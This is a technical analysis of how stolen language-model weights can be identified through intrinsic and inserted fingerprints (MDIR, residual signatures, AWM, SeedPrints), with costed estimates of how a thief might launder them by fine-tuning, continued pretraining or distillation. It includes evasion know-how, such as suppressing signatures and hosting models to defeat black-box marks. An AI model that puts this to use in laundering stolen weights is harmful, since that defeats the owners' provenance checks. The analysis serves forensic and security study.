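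On the thief's cluster, training the reference model on 12 billion tokens would take half an hour and cost about $50,000. That is probably too little training for a model a thousand times the size of the one in the experiment. If the training had to grow in proportion to the model, it would take three weeks and cost about $50 million. The disguise this training produced wore off in the experiment.

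Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge gaps in MDIR. It can identify many combinations of output-preserving changes but not all, and its current numerical methods might miss some. A negative result on the embeddings alone doesn't clear a suspect. MDIR also can't determine which of two related models came first, so an accusation of theft needs other evidence, such as dated records.

### Centered residual signatures: multiplying the reordering away

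Thakur and Khoury avoid the alignment step. Most language models consist of residual blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to its input. In the simplest kind, a matrix W_in carries the input to the hidden units and a matrix W_out carries their results back. The check multiplies the two to get the branch product:

M = W_out × W_in

Reordering the hidden units shuffles the rows of W_in and the columns of W_out in the same way, and the two shuffles cancel in the product. Take a toy block with two hidden units:

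- W_in has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and W_out has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (23, 34) and (31, 46).
- After someone swaps the hidden units, W_in has rows (3, 4) and (1, 2), and W_out has rows (6, 5) and (8, 7). The product is still (23, 34) and (31, 46).

Doubling one unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones cancels in the same way.

The branch product can't serve as a fingerprint as it stands, because training tends to align the branch products of all residual networks with the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Thakur and Khoury suspect this happens because each block learns a small correction to a signal that would pass through anyway. The pattern didn't appear when they trained a similar network without the route that lets the signal bypass each block. A check based only on this pattern did slightly worse than chance at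 telling related models from unrelated ones.

The check therefore removes the identity part, which gives the method its name:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries, d is the width of the matrix and I is the identity matrix. In the toy block the diagonal sums to 69, so the check subtracts 34.5 from each diagonal entry, which leaves the rows (−11.5, 34) and (31, 11.5). In one test on small language models, this step reduced the average similarity between unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

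The examiner then pairs up the blocks of the two models, calculates the cosine similarity of each pair's remainders, and averages the results. Related models should score close to 1 and unrelated ones close to 0.

When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units of the four public models mentioned earlier, this score changed by less than one part in ten million. On small networks, they combined shuffling with rescaling and then fine-tuned the result. The score still separated every derived model from every unrelated one, but two older checks, which compared the weights more directly, ranked the derived models below the unrelated ones.

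Pruning and quantization do change the branch product, because they alter what the model computes. Pruning deletes the least important weights, and quantization stores each weight with fewer digits. Developers use both to make models cheaper to run. The table gives the scores for language models with about 30 million parameters.

| Change to the model | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
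| Quantized to 8 or 6 bits | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned for one pass | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Pruned by 30% to 70% | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| None: independently trained | 0.003 | 0.000 |

No unrelated model scored above 0.004. In even smaller networks, those with 85% of their weights pruned still scored 0.58 or higher, while unrelated networks scored at most 0.20. At full size, two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 scored above 0.99, and Code Llama, which was trained much more heavily afterward, scored 0.336. Seven unrelated models of the same shape scored 0.0004 or less.

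Some intrinsic fingerprints are less durable. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared white-box methods and found that pruning almost completely removed the similarity measured by PCS, and that ICS scores stayed below 0.58 in every case. An examiner who picks the wrong check could clear a stolen model that its developer had only compressed.

### How sure an examiner can be

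Unlike MDIR, the residual score has no formula for converting it into a probability, so the examiner scores the original against independently trained models of the same shape and uses the highest result as the threshold. With seven such models, the smallest possible p-value is one in eight. The gap between 0.336 and 0.0004 is much stronger evidence than that p-value suggests, but seven comparisons can't support a claim of one error in a million.

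More comparisons would help only if they involved models with separate origins. One benchmark contains 84 unrelated pairs, but they all involve the same three original networks. If a stolen frontier model has an unusual design, there may be no independent model of the same shape to compare it with.

A similarity score can also mislead the public when it is reported without the scores of unrelated models for comparison. *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing public models, describes a dispute over Pangu, a model that critics suspected was derived from Alibaba's Qwen. People argued for days about a similarity of 0.927 until someone compared it with the scores of unrelated pairs. The tool now includes this comparison with every score and reports only that the weights are consistent with derivation.

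The residual check is more restrictive because both models must have the same number of layers and the same width. It also fails under certain changes to a model's internal coordinates. Thakur and Khoury argue that these changes would break the models now in wide use, but they didn't test this on a large model. MDIR explicitly tests for coordinate changes and can compare models of different widths, so running both checks is safer than relying on either alone.

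Running both checks would take an examiner little time or computing power. The residual score took 5 milliseconds on the small language models, and MDIR can begin with a single pair of matrices on a modest computer. But both checks require the original weights as well as the suspect model's. If the stolen model was never public, outside researchers can't do the comparison unless the owner gives them access.

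### The price of suppressing the signal

Thakur and Khoury also tried deliberately suppressing their signal in small 24-layer networks. Lowering the score to the level of an unrelated model raised the network's error by 1.5%, and pushing it reliably below that level raised the error by 12%.

These percentages don't convert directly into lost revenue or lost months. As a rough illustration, if a stolen model's value fell by the same percentage as its error rose, an eight-month lead worth $610 million would lose about $9 million at the threshold and $73 million below it. The $73 million loss is slightly more than the $70 million that the thief in the earlier example was willing to spend on laundering. The $9 million loss looks affordable, but a model right at the threshold could fall on either side of it.

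The result may not carry over to large models, because these networks were only 64 channels wide and didn't process language. In full-size models the scores of unrelated pairs are much closer to zero, so a thief would have to suppress more of the signal, but would also have far more weights to adjust. The experiment covered one method of suppression and one check, and nobody tested whether MDIR would still have recognised the altered networks. It does show that a cheap attack on this check is possible in principle, so an analyst shouldn't treat 12% of the model's value as a minimum for Q.

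### Inserted marks under light fine-tuning

Inserted marks vary much more in durability. Many schemes fine-tune the model to give a particular reply to a secret prompt, and later training on other material can erase that behavior. In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned marked models for two passes over three public sets of instructions or conversations, each with 6,000 to 52,000 examples. On Llama 2 and Llama 3, two older schemes called IF-SFT and Chain&Hash dropped from at least 90% correct replies to zero in every test. On Qwen2.5, Chain&Hash kept at most 10%, while IF-SFT kept between 12.5% and 87.5%.

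This much fine-tuning would cost the thief around $220. Two passes over 52,000 examples, at a generous 500 tokens each, would take about eight seconds on the thief's cluster.

KinGuard trains the model on more than 300 short texts about two invented families, and the owner later tests how well a suspect model can continue them. After the same fine-tuning, KinGuard scored between 62% and 100%. These figures aren't comparable with those for the older schemes, because KinGuard's score measures how well the test separates the family texts from other texts, and chance gives 50%. An unmarked Llama 2 scored 55%, so a result of 62% is weak evidence.

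*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) makes marks more durable by using replies that are sensible but uncommon. Teaching the model a reply that already fits its predictions takes a smaller change to the weights than teaching it a random one, and later training is less likely to undo that change. The researchers inserted 1,024 marks into Llama-3.1-8B and then fine-tuned it on one of the same instruction sets. Between 77% and 97% of the marks survived, depending on how strongly the researchers had protected the model's general abilities during insertion. An older design with random replies kept 9% to 40%. With 8,192 marks, the new design still kept more than 60%.

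Losing a quarter of the marks hardly weakens the evidence. The researchers chose each reply at random from three candidates, so an unrelated model should match at most about a third of them. Their formula limits the chance of a false match to

exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

where M is the number of marks, m is the number that match and k is the number of candidates. With 1,024 marks, 788 matches and three candidates, the limit is about 10^−170. An owner with many marks can therefore afford to lose a lot of them, while an owner with ten marks can't.

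*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of the tested models kept their marks after fine-tuning on general instructions and on medical conversations. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) reports that its marks remained fully readable after pruning and after quantization to 4 or 8 bits. It warns, however, that continued fine-tuning can overwrite marks, especially if the new data teaches the model to respond to instructions differently.

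Without the secret prompts, the thief can't confirm that fine-tuning has removed the marks, so the $220 buys an uncertain reduction in p. But a mark helps the owner only if it was in the copy the thief took. A company that marks its models just before release would find no mark in a version stolen from its training cluster a month earlier.

Even a mark that survives in the weights may be hard to detect through a service that the thief runs. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten black-box schemes in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* They found that a host who controls the model's outputs could evade nine of them on 94% to 100% of test queries, and the tenth on 65%, with little loss of usefulness. A thief who keeps the weights private may therefore keep p low at almost no cost, but one who publishes them must change them enough to defeat the white-box checks.

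## Continued pretraining: how much training a fingerprint survives

A thief who wants to publish the weights could keep training the stolen model on ordinary text until white-box checks no longer match it to the original. No one has published a case of this working against the best current checks. The most heavily retrained model in the published tests was trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens, and its weights still clearly matched the original's. An older check failed on a model trained on one trillion additional tokens.

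### Why training leaves a fingerprint in place

MDIR works because training hardly rotates a model's coordinate system. To see why, consider a toy model with two weights, x and y, whose predictions depend only on the distance √(x² + y²). Suppose the weights start at (3, 4), a distance of 5, and the error would be smaller at a distance of 6. Plain gradient descent, which moves the weights in whichever direction reduces the error fastest, takes them straight outward to (3.6, 4.8). The distance grows, but the angle stays at 53.1 degrees however long the training lasts. A second model that started at (4, −3) would reach the same distance at a different angle, so an examiner could tell them apart by angle and recognise a copy of either.

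Zhang and Goldstein make this argument for whole language models. They separate the directions in which the weights can move into α, which leave the outputs unchanged, and β, which affect them. The error does not depend on α, so

∂Loss/∂α = 0

and training leaves α at its random starting value. In a model with 4,096 channels, rotating the coordinate system accounts for 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 of these directions, or about 8.4 million.

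The argument is exact for plain gradient descent and a few newer algorithms such as Muon, if arithmetic is perfectly precise. It is only approximate for Adam and its variant AdamW, which scale each weight's update separately according to the size of its recent gradients. In the toy model, Adam's first step would change both weights by the same amount, say to (3.7, 4.7), changing the angle to 51.8 degrees. Many such steps could in principle erase a fingerprint, but Zhang and Goldstein found very strong matches in models that developers had trained on trillions more tokens with AdamW.

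Most current models multiply each channel by a learned factor, and Thakur and Khoury point out that rotating such a model changes its outputs. The gradient along the directions of rotation is therefore not exactly zero, whichever algorithm the developer uses.

The argument also doesn't show that β survives further training. Such training is meant to change what the model does, so a check that measures those weights should weaken as the model learns new material. How fast it weakens has to be measured by experiment.

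### AWM and the most heavily retrained models

The best evidence comes from *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a two-stage check built to survive heavy retraining.

In the first, the examiner undoes any reordering of the channels. Using the tokens in both vocabularies, the examiner calculates the cosine similarity between every channel of one model's embeddings and every channel of the other's. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the best one-to-one matching. A negative similarity between matched channels means somebody flipped the sign, so the examiner flips it back.

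In the second stage, the examiner compares the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly the model connects each token to earlier ones. Zeng and colleagues chose these because the surrounding calculations restrict how a thief can alter them without changing the model's behaviour. Some rotations are still possible, so the check needs a measure that rotations can't affect. If X is one of these matrices with a row for each channel, the check uses the table of products between rows, K = XXᵀ. Multiplying X by a rotation U leaves the table unchanged, because XU(XU)ᵀ = XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The similarity of two tables is

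HSIC(K₁, K₂) / √(HSIC(K₁, K₁) × HSIC(K₂, K₂))

where HSIC measures how far two tables vary together, much as a covariance does for two lists of numbers. The check uses a version corrected for bias and averages the result over all the layers. The whole comparison takes under 30 seconds on a single consumer graphics card.

Zeng and colleagues tested 60 related pairs of models, ten for each of six kinds of modification: fine-tuning, continued pretraining, reinforcement learning, pruning, adding images or sound, and conversion to a mixture of experts. They also tested 90 unrelated pairs, formed by comparing ten independent models of about 7 billion parameters with each other and doing the same for ten of about 13 billion. No unrelated pair had a similarity above 1.5%, and every related pair scored higher than every unrelated one. Because the 90 unrelated pairs involve only 20 models, they are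 weaker evidence about false matches than 90 pairs with no models in common would be.

To compare different checks, the researchers converted each similarity into a Z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for unrelated pairs. A nearly untouched copy scores about 355 on AWM. The table shows some of the models with the most further training. Its similarities are estimates based on other models for which Zeng and colleagues give both the similarity and the Z-score.

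| Model | Further training (tokens) | AWM Z-score | AWM similarity (estimate) | HuRef Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 520 billion | 251 | 71% | 9.4 |
| Code Llama 70B | 520 billion | 241 | 68% | 3.4 |
| Llemma 7B | 700 billion | 250 | 71% | 8.2 |
| Qwen2-Math 7B | 700 billion | 183 | 52% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 1 trillion | 178 | 50% | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.5 trillion | 135 | 38% | 0.6 |

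HuRef, an older check that is nearly perfect on ordinary fine-tuned models, gave the three Qwen models scores that an unrelated model could easily get. At a 1% false-match rate, it caught only half of the ten models with continued pretraining. Continued pretraining can therefore defeat a check, and p depends on which check the examiner runs.

AWM's similarity also fell a long way. The lowest score among all 60 related pairs was 12, for Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta had pruned from a model eight times its size. That score corresponds to a similarity of nearly 4%, which is still more than twice the highest similarity for an unrelated pair.

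Nobody has found how much continued pretraining it takes for AWM to fail, and extrapolations differ widely. Alibaba built Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder from the same 7-billion-parameter base, and similarity to that base was about 12 points lower for the model trained on 4.5 trillion more tokens. If similarity fell in a straight line, it would reach the level of unrelated models after about 19 trillion tokens. If it instead fell 12 points with each 5.5-fold increase in training, it would take roughly a quadrillion. The two models also trained on different material, so the comparison is weak evidence for either figure.

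### Traces of the random start

In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for a fingerprint that exists before training begins. They found that even an untrained language model, whose weights are random, predicts some tokens much more often than others. When they fed it 10,000 random sequences, about 20% of the tokens accounted for its predictions on 80% of the inputs. Which tokens it predicted most often depended on the seed, the number that determines the random starting weights. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes the same bias and also uses it as a fingerprint.

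Training hides most of this pattern. In one experiment, the rank correlation between a trained model's preferences and those at its random start was only about 0.006, though it stayed above the level of chance and seemed to settle there. SeedPrints detects such a weak signal by combining many measurements:

1. The examiner feeds the same random inputs to both models and finds the outputs to which each gives the lowest average scores.
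2. For every output on both lists, the examiner ranks the inputs by how strongly each model favours that output, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings.
3. A statistical test compares these correlations with ones from random noise. A p-value below 0.01 counts as a match.

Tong and colleagues trained small models on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then continued training them on either children's stories or computer code. After the training on code, all four older checks missed the relationship between the original models and their descendants, while SeedPrints found it with a p-value close to zero. The older checks failed partly because the researchers applied a fixed cut-off of 0.8. One of them, ICS, scored the true descendant at 0.123 and an unrelated model at 0.026, so a cut-off based on unrelated models' scores might have identified the descendant.

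The signal was less reliable on full-size models. The table compares three checks on two models derived from Llama 2: Vicuna, which was lightly fine-tuned, and the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, which was trained on about 500 billion more tokens.

| Check | Vicuna | Code Llama | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM similarity | 99.95% | about 71% | at most 1.5% |
| Centered residual score | 0.996 | 0.336 | at most 0.0004 |
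| SeedPrints p-value | 10^−96 | 0.002 | above 0.01 |

Code Llama lost about two-thirds of its residual score, but what remained was still more than 800 times the highest score for an unrelated model.

The SeedPrints result is much closer to failure. About two in every thousand unrelated models would produce a p-value as low as 0.002 by chance, so it wouldn't support an accusation if the examiner had searched a large public collection for matches. Tong and colleagues published no SeedPrints result for a model trained from a known base on trillions of further tokens, and SeedPrints might fail before AWM does because its margin is so small.

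On LeaFBench, where most of the derived models were lightly modified, SeedPrints and two older checks all separated related from unrelated models almost perfectly. In the conference version of *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that such evaluations can give a false sense of safety, because lineage is considerably easier to detect after fine-tuning.

### The Pangu dispute

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu depended on whether a fingerprint could survive this much training. Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025. On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

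*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) uses a very simple statistic, the standard deviation of the entries in each attention matrix (query, key, value and output) at every layer. Plotting it from the first layer to the last gives four curves per model. The researchers rescaled these curves and calculated the correlation between the two models. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, which average 0.927. Most other pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7, although some models within the Qwen family reached 0.9.

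Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had converted Qwen into a mixture of experts and continued training it. TMTPost reported further evidence, a notice in Huawei's published code reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation the next day. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab acknowledged using other open-source code but said it had followed the relevant standards. That could explain the copyright notice, since a developer can reuse Alibaba's code without using its weights. The HonestAGI analysis later disappeared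 from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy.

An obvious criticism of the statistic is that it reduces each matrix, which holds millions of numbers, to a single number, leaving only a few dozen points per curve to compare. Two models whose layers change in a similar way with depth will correlate whether or not they are related. When Tong and colleagues tested the statistic, a small model scored 0.950, higher than the score for Pangu and Qwen, against an unrelated model that had trained further on children's stories. A true descendant that had trained further on code scored only 0.489.

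Those were 12-layer models, however, and Yoon and colleagues had warned that their method might not work below a billion parameters. The method does better on large models. Code Llama scored 0.948 against Llama 2, and the statistic was 99.6% accurate on LeaFBench, where it is called PDF. Pangu's correlation of 0.927 was a good reason to run a stronger check, but it didn't prove copying.

Later work has not settled the dispute over Pangu's origin. Zhang and Goldstein compared 25 models and still listed its origin as unclear in February 2026. Zeng and colleagues cite the dispute as a reason for better checks, but Pangu isn't among their 150 pairs.

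The case matters for estimating p because Huawei's technical report describes training on 13 trillion tokens. If the accusers are right, a visible trace survived a change of structure and more than twice as much further training as Qwen2.5-Coder had. If Huawei is right, two unrelated models reached 0.927, and the statistic can produce a serious false accusation.

### What the training would cost

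The thief's cluster can train the reference model on about 0.58 trillion tokens a day. Matching Qwen2.5-Coder's 5.5 trillion tokens would take

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (5.5 × 10^12) = 1.65 × 10^25 operations

or about nine and a half days, and cost $23 million. The table adds the cost of delay for an eight-month lead worth $610 million, using the squared rule for how a lead loses value.

| Further training (tokens) | Days | Computing (K) | Delay (D) | Total |
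|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 trillion | 0.9 | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| 1 trillion | 1.7 | $4 million | $9 million | $13 million |
| 5.5 trillion | 9.5 | $23 million | $47 million | $70 million |
| 15 trillion | 26 | $63 million | $124 million | $187 million |
| 50 trillion | 87 | $208 million | $358 million | $566 million |

Continued pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens costs the thief $70 million, and if the published results carry over, AWM would still find a match. An examiner with both sets of weights would be almost as likely to identify the model as before, so the spending does little to help the thief avoid the penalty. The training may still be worth doing for other reasons.

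Training on 5.5 trillion tokens may not change a large model as much as it changed a small one. For Qwen2.5-Coder, those tokens were about 30% of the roughly 18 trillion that Alibaba had used to pretrain Qwen2.5. The same share of the reference model's 50 trillion would be 15 trillion tokens, which would take 26 days. If the tokens needed grow in proportion to the number of parameters, the thief would need hundreds of trillions, several times the original pretraining. The two sizes of Code Llama suggest that size matters less than this. Zeng and colleagues list the same amount of further training for both, and the model with ten times as many parameters had nearly the same AWM score.

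The thief also needs the data. A laboratory that already trains large models probably has 5.5 trillion tokens, but the data has to be good enough not to degrade a model stolen from a better laboratory. The thief could generate some of the text with the stolen model. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating all 5.5 trillion would take at least three more days and cost at least $8 million more, and realistic speeds would raise both figures considerably.

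Training on new data, even good data, tends to overwrite abilities that the data doesn't exercise, which researchers call forgetting. Developers limit forgetting by mixing in data similar to the original and by making smaller adjustments at each step. Both methods keep the model closer to its starting point, so a thief who uses them to preserve the model's abilities probably preserves the fingerprint too. Zeng and colleagues compared only weights, so their results can't be used to estimate Q. If forgetting removed 5% of the value of the eight-month lead, it would add about $30 million to the thief's costs.

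Training on trillions of tokens of general text would particularly erode the instruction-following, tool use and long reasoning that the model learned in post-training. The thief would have to restore these abilities, but could do so by training the altered model on the original's answers instead of redoing post-training from scratch. Generating 50 billion tokens of answers would take about 42 minutes on the cluster at the theoretical maximum speed, and training on them would take about two hours. Even if both steps took ten times as long, the repair would take about a day. It would also make the altered model behave more like the original, which could help an examiner who looks for similarities in behaviour.

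### Models that nobody was trying to hide

All this evidence comes from models whose developers wanted better programming or mathematics, openly named the model they had started from, and had no reason to disguise the weights. The argument about vanishing gradients also assumes ordinary training, in which nothing rewards a change that doesn't affect the outputs. A thief who knows which check to expect could train the model to change its fingerprint as well as to predict text, and the gradient would then no longer be zero in directions that change only the fingerprint.

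Neither AWM's 60 related pairs nor the descendants in SeedPrints include a full-size model trained on trillions of tokens to defeat a fingerprint check. The closest published test is Thakur and Khoury's attempt to suppress their own residual score, which involved only small networks.

The range of models is narrow too. Only one of the ten continued-pretraining pairs in AWM involves more than a trillion further tokens, and the largest model has 70 billion parameters, compared with 500 billion active parameters in the reference case. Public collections also can't contain a known example of successful laundering, because if a developer had secretly retrained someone else's model beyond recognition, researchers would count the result as an independent model.

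An analyst can therefore assume that ordinary continued pretraining leaves p almost unchanged if the examiner has both sets of weights and uses a strong check. For training meant to remove the fingerprint, p is unknown, but the cost still limits when such training is worthwhile. If the penalty is $100 million and the thief spends $70 million training on 5.5 trillion tokens, the training has to cut the chance of identification by 70 percentage points to break even, before counting any loss of capability.

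## Distillation into a fresh network

A thief can get past checks for inherited weights by distilling the stolen model into a new network and publishing only the new network. If the new network is as large as the stolen model, the computing costs $28 million to $278 million on the thief's cluster, depending on how long the thief trains it. The $28 million model would probably be weaker, and the lost capability could cost the thief far more than the computing.

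### Why the weights don't match

A student that starts from random weights has its own coordinate system, like any independently trained model. Learning to match the teacher's outputs doesn't change that, because many arrangements of weights produce the same outputs. Checks such as MDIR and AWM should therefore find no alignment between the student's weights and the teacher's.

Thakur and Khoury tested the residual score on small language models, including three distilled students. Each student learned half from children's stories and half from its teacher's outputs. The students scored 0.002 on average, about the same as independently trained models, while every true descendant scored at least 0.855.

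These students did not copy their teachers closely, though. Distillation increased how often student and teacher agreed on the most likely next token by only 1.4 percentage points. The experiment doesn't show how a large student that closely imitates its teacher would score, but the argument about random starts doesn't depend on the student's size.

Many models that developers call distilled did not start from random weights. *AttnDiff* (2026) covers four distilled models built on existing Qwen and Llama models. Two white-box checks, PCS and ICS, gave them similarities of 0.97 to 0.9998 with the models they were built on. A thief who starts distillation from the stolen weights therefore still ends up with a model descended from them.

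### What the student learns from

Suppose a training text contains the words "the hikers reached the summit". In ordinary pretraining, the model learns only that "summit" came next. In distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, which might be 70% for "summit", 20% for "top" and 10% for "lake".

The usual measure of how far the student is from the teacher is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

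KL = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. If the student gives the three words 50%, 30% and 20%, the divergence is 0.085. It reaches zero only when the two models agree exactly. Developers average it over all positions in the text and often mix it with the ordinary training error:

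loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × distillation loss

A teacher's full output contains much more information than a single word. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained models with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a teacher supplied that many probabilities at every position.

A firm that queries someone else's model sees far less. Commercial interfaces typically don't expose the raw scores behind the probabilities, according to *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). Xu, Robey and colleagues write in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* that frontier developers now hide their models' reasoning to hinder distillation. If the interface returns only text, the firm gets one word drawn from the distribution each time it asks, so it would have to ask many times to estimate how likely "lake" was.

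*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that when DeepSeek distilled between its own models for V4, it matched probabilities across the whole vocabulary because estimates based on single tokens are noisy and can make training unstable. Storing every probability for 5 trillion tokens would take more than a million terabytes, so DeepSeek instead stores the much smaller internal state of the teacher's last layer and recalculates the probabilities from it, which requires the teacher's weights.

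Holding the weights also makes distillation cheaper, because the thief can run the teacher over text they already have and record its probabilities at every position in one pass, without generating anything. At the reference speed, this costs about $1.40 per million tokens.

### What distillation costs

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, break the computing into parts. By the usual rules of thumb, each token takes six operations per parameter to train the student and two to run the teacher. Their formula also has a term for training the teacher, but the thief's victim has already paid for that. This leaves

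operations ≈ (2 × teacher parameters + 6 × student parameters) × tokens

If the student and teacher each have 500 billion active parameters and the student trains on 50 trillion tokens, distillation takes 8 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13), or 2 × 10^26 operations. That is a third more than the owner used for pretraining, because the thief has to run the teacher as well as train the student. The table adds the cost of delay for an eight-month lead worth $610 million.

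| Student's active parameters | Tokens | Days | Computing (K) | Delay (D) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 50 trillion | 116 | $278 million | $442 million | $720 million |
| 500 billion | 15 trillion | 35 | $83 million | $162 million | $245 million |
| 500 billion | 5 trillion | 12 | $28 million | $57 million | $85 million |
| 100 billion | 5 trillion | 4.6 | $11 million | $23 million | $34 million |

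Distillation on 50 trillion tokens costs this thief more than the lead is worth. The computing alone costs $70 million more than pretraining a model of the same size without a teacher.

The 5-trillion-token version is more plausible. Its computing bill roughly equals the $30 million that the theft might save on a final training run, so the thief would keep the lead but lose that saving. The $85 million total also exceeds the $70 million that the thief in the first example would pay for laundering. A thief facing a larger penalty might still pay $85 million if the student is nearly as good as the stolen model.

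A smaller student costs less to train and run, but it can retain less of the teacher's capability. The training cost doesn't fall in proportion to the student's size, because the thief still has to run the same large teacher. A student with a fifth of the parameters costs two-fifths as much to train as a full-size one.

### How much general knowledge a short run transfers

Training on five trillion tokens would give the student ten tokens per active parameter. A common rule of thumb is that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the most efficient use of a computing budget, and the stolen model had 100. The student would therefore be undertrained by ordinary standards, and the teacher's richer signal would have to make up the difference.

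Busbridge and colleagues measured how well distillation works with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. In their scaling law, the student's error equals the teacher's error plus a term that generally shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens. When a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary pretraining until training compute reaches a threshold that grows with the student's size, after which ordinary pretraining catches up. A very large student trained on relatively little data should therefore benefit from distillation, if the law still holds for a model 40 times larger than any they tested.

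They also found that improving the teacher eventually makes the student worse, an effect called the capacity gap. They attribute it to a difference between the teacher's and student's ability to learn, which depends on training as well as size. So a student the same size as the teacher but with a tenth of its training could still be affected.

Lu and Liu ran the closest published experiment to the thief's problem. They trained a teacher with 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, then used it to help train a fresh student of the same size on 50 billion tokens, a sixth as many. The table compares the distilled student with a model trained on the same 50 billion tokens without a teacher. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The distilled student's figures are estimates from the average improvements Lu and Liu report.

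| Measure | No teacher | Distilled student | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on similar text | 12.2 | 11.8 | 10.2 | 20% |
| Perplexity on other kinds of text | 15.7 | 14.5 | 12.8 | 41% |
| Accuracy on 15 benchmarks | 40.1% | 41.8% | 43.2% | 56% |

The student did about as well on the benchmarks as a model that Lu and Liu trained without a teacher on 80 billion tokens. On text similar to the training data, its performance matched ordinary training on closer to 65 billion. But each token of distillation takes eight operations per parameter instead of six, so the student used as much computing as ordinary training on 67 billion tokens, and distillation saved some data but very little computing.

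If the same ratios held for the reference model, a student distilled on 5 trillion tokens would resemble a model pretrained without a teacher on 6.5 to 8 trillion, well short of 50 trillion. The student would also need the right kind of text, because the teacher can only provide a training signal on the text used to train the student.

This extrapolates from a model with 1.7 billion parameters to one with 500 billion, so the exact numbers are unreliable. The benchmarks were multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and reasoning, on which even the teacher scored below 50%. Larger students may learn more from each token, as Busbridge and colleagues' results suggest, but neither study supports the idea that a tenth of the tokens would recover nearly everything the teacher learned in pretraining.

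### Why skills are cheaper to copy

The evidence is much better for skills that developers add in post-training, such as mathematical reasoning and programming. Developers usually teach these with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving a problem. A long attempt may receive only one reward, at the end. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that distillation gives feedback on every token instead.

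In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher grades it token by token. In one common version, the reward for each token is

reward = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is −1.39 and training makes that token less likely. The student learns from its own mistakes, which it would not encounter if it were trained only on the teacher's answers.

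Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, each used to improve a copy of the same partly trained model with 8 billion parameters. AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | – |
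| After reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| After on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results with a tenth of the computing. The comparison leaves out the computing used to create the teacher, which an honest developer would have to count but someone who stole the teacher would not.

The students also came close to their teachers' scores. Alibaba distilled its smaller Qwen3 models from a 32-billion-parameter model or a larger one. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 79.3 on AIME 2024, against 81.4 for the 32-billion-parameter model, and the two were level on a test of calling software tools. The student trailed by more on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it scored 64.0 against 68.4.

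Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, got similar savings. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises its results. A model with 8 billion parameters reached 60% on AIME 2024 after training on the teacher's answers to 400,000 prompts, and 70% after about 150 further steps of on-policy distillation. Getting to 70% with the teacher's answers alone would have taken an estimated 2 million prompts.

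Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, tested whether the result depends on model size. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics. When student and teacher were the same size, the student's best score was within half a point of the score from direct reinforcement learning, at all five sizes. Teachers larger than the student generally added little, and the smallest student did worse with the largest teacher than with a medium-sized one. These results are encouraging for a thief whose student is the same size as the teacher, but they cover only mathematics and Qwen2.5 models.

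Laboratories now use on-policy distillation on much larger models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilling them into a single model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this with twelve teachers of 250 billion parameters each.

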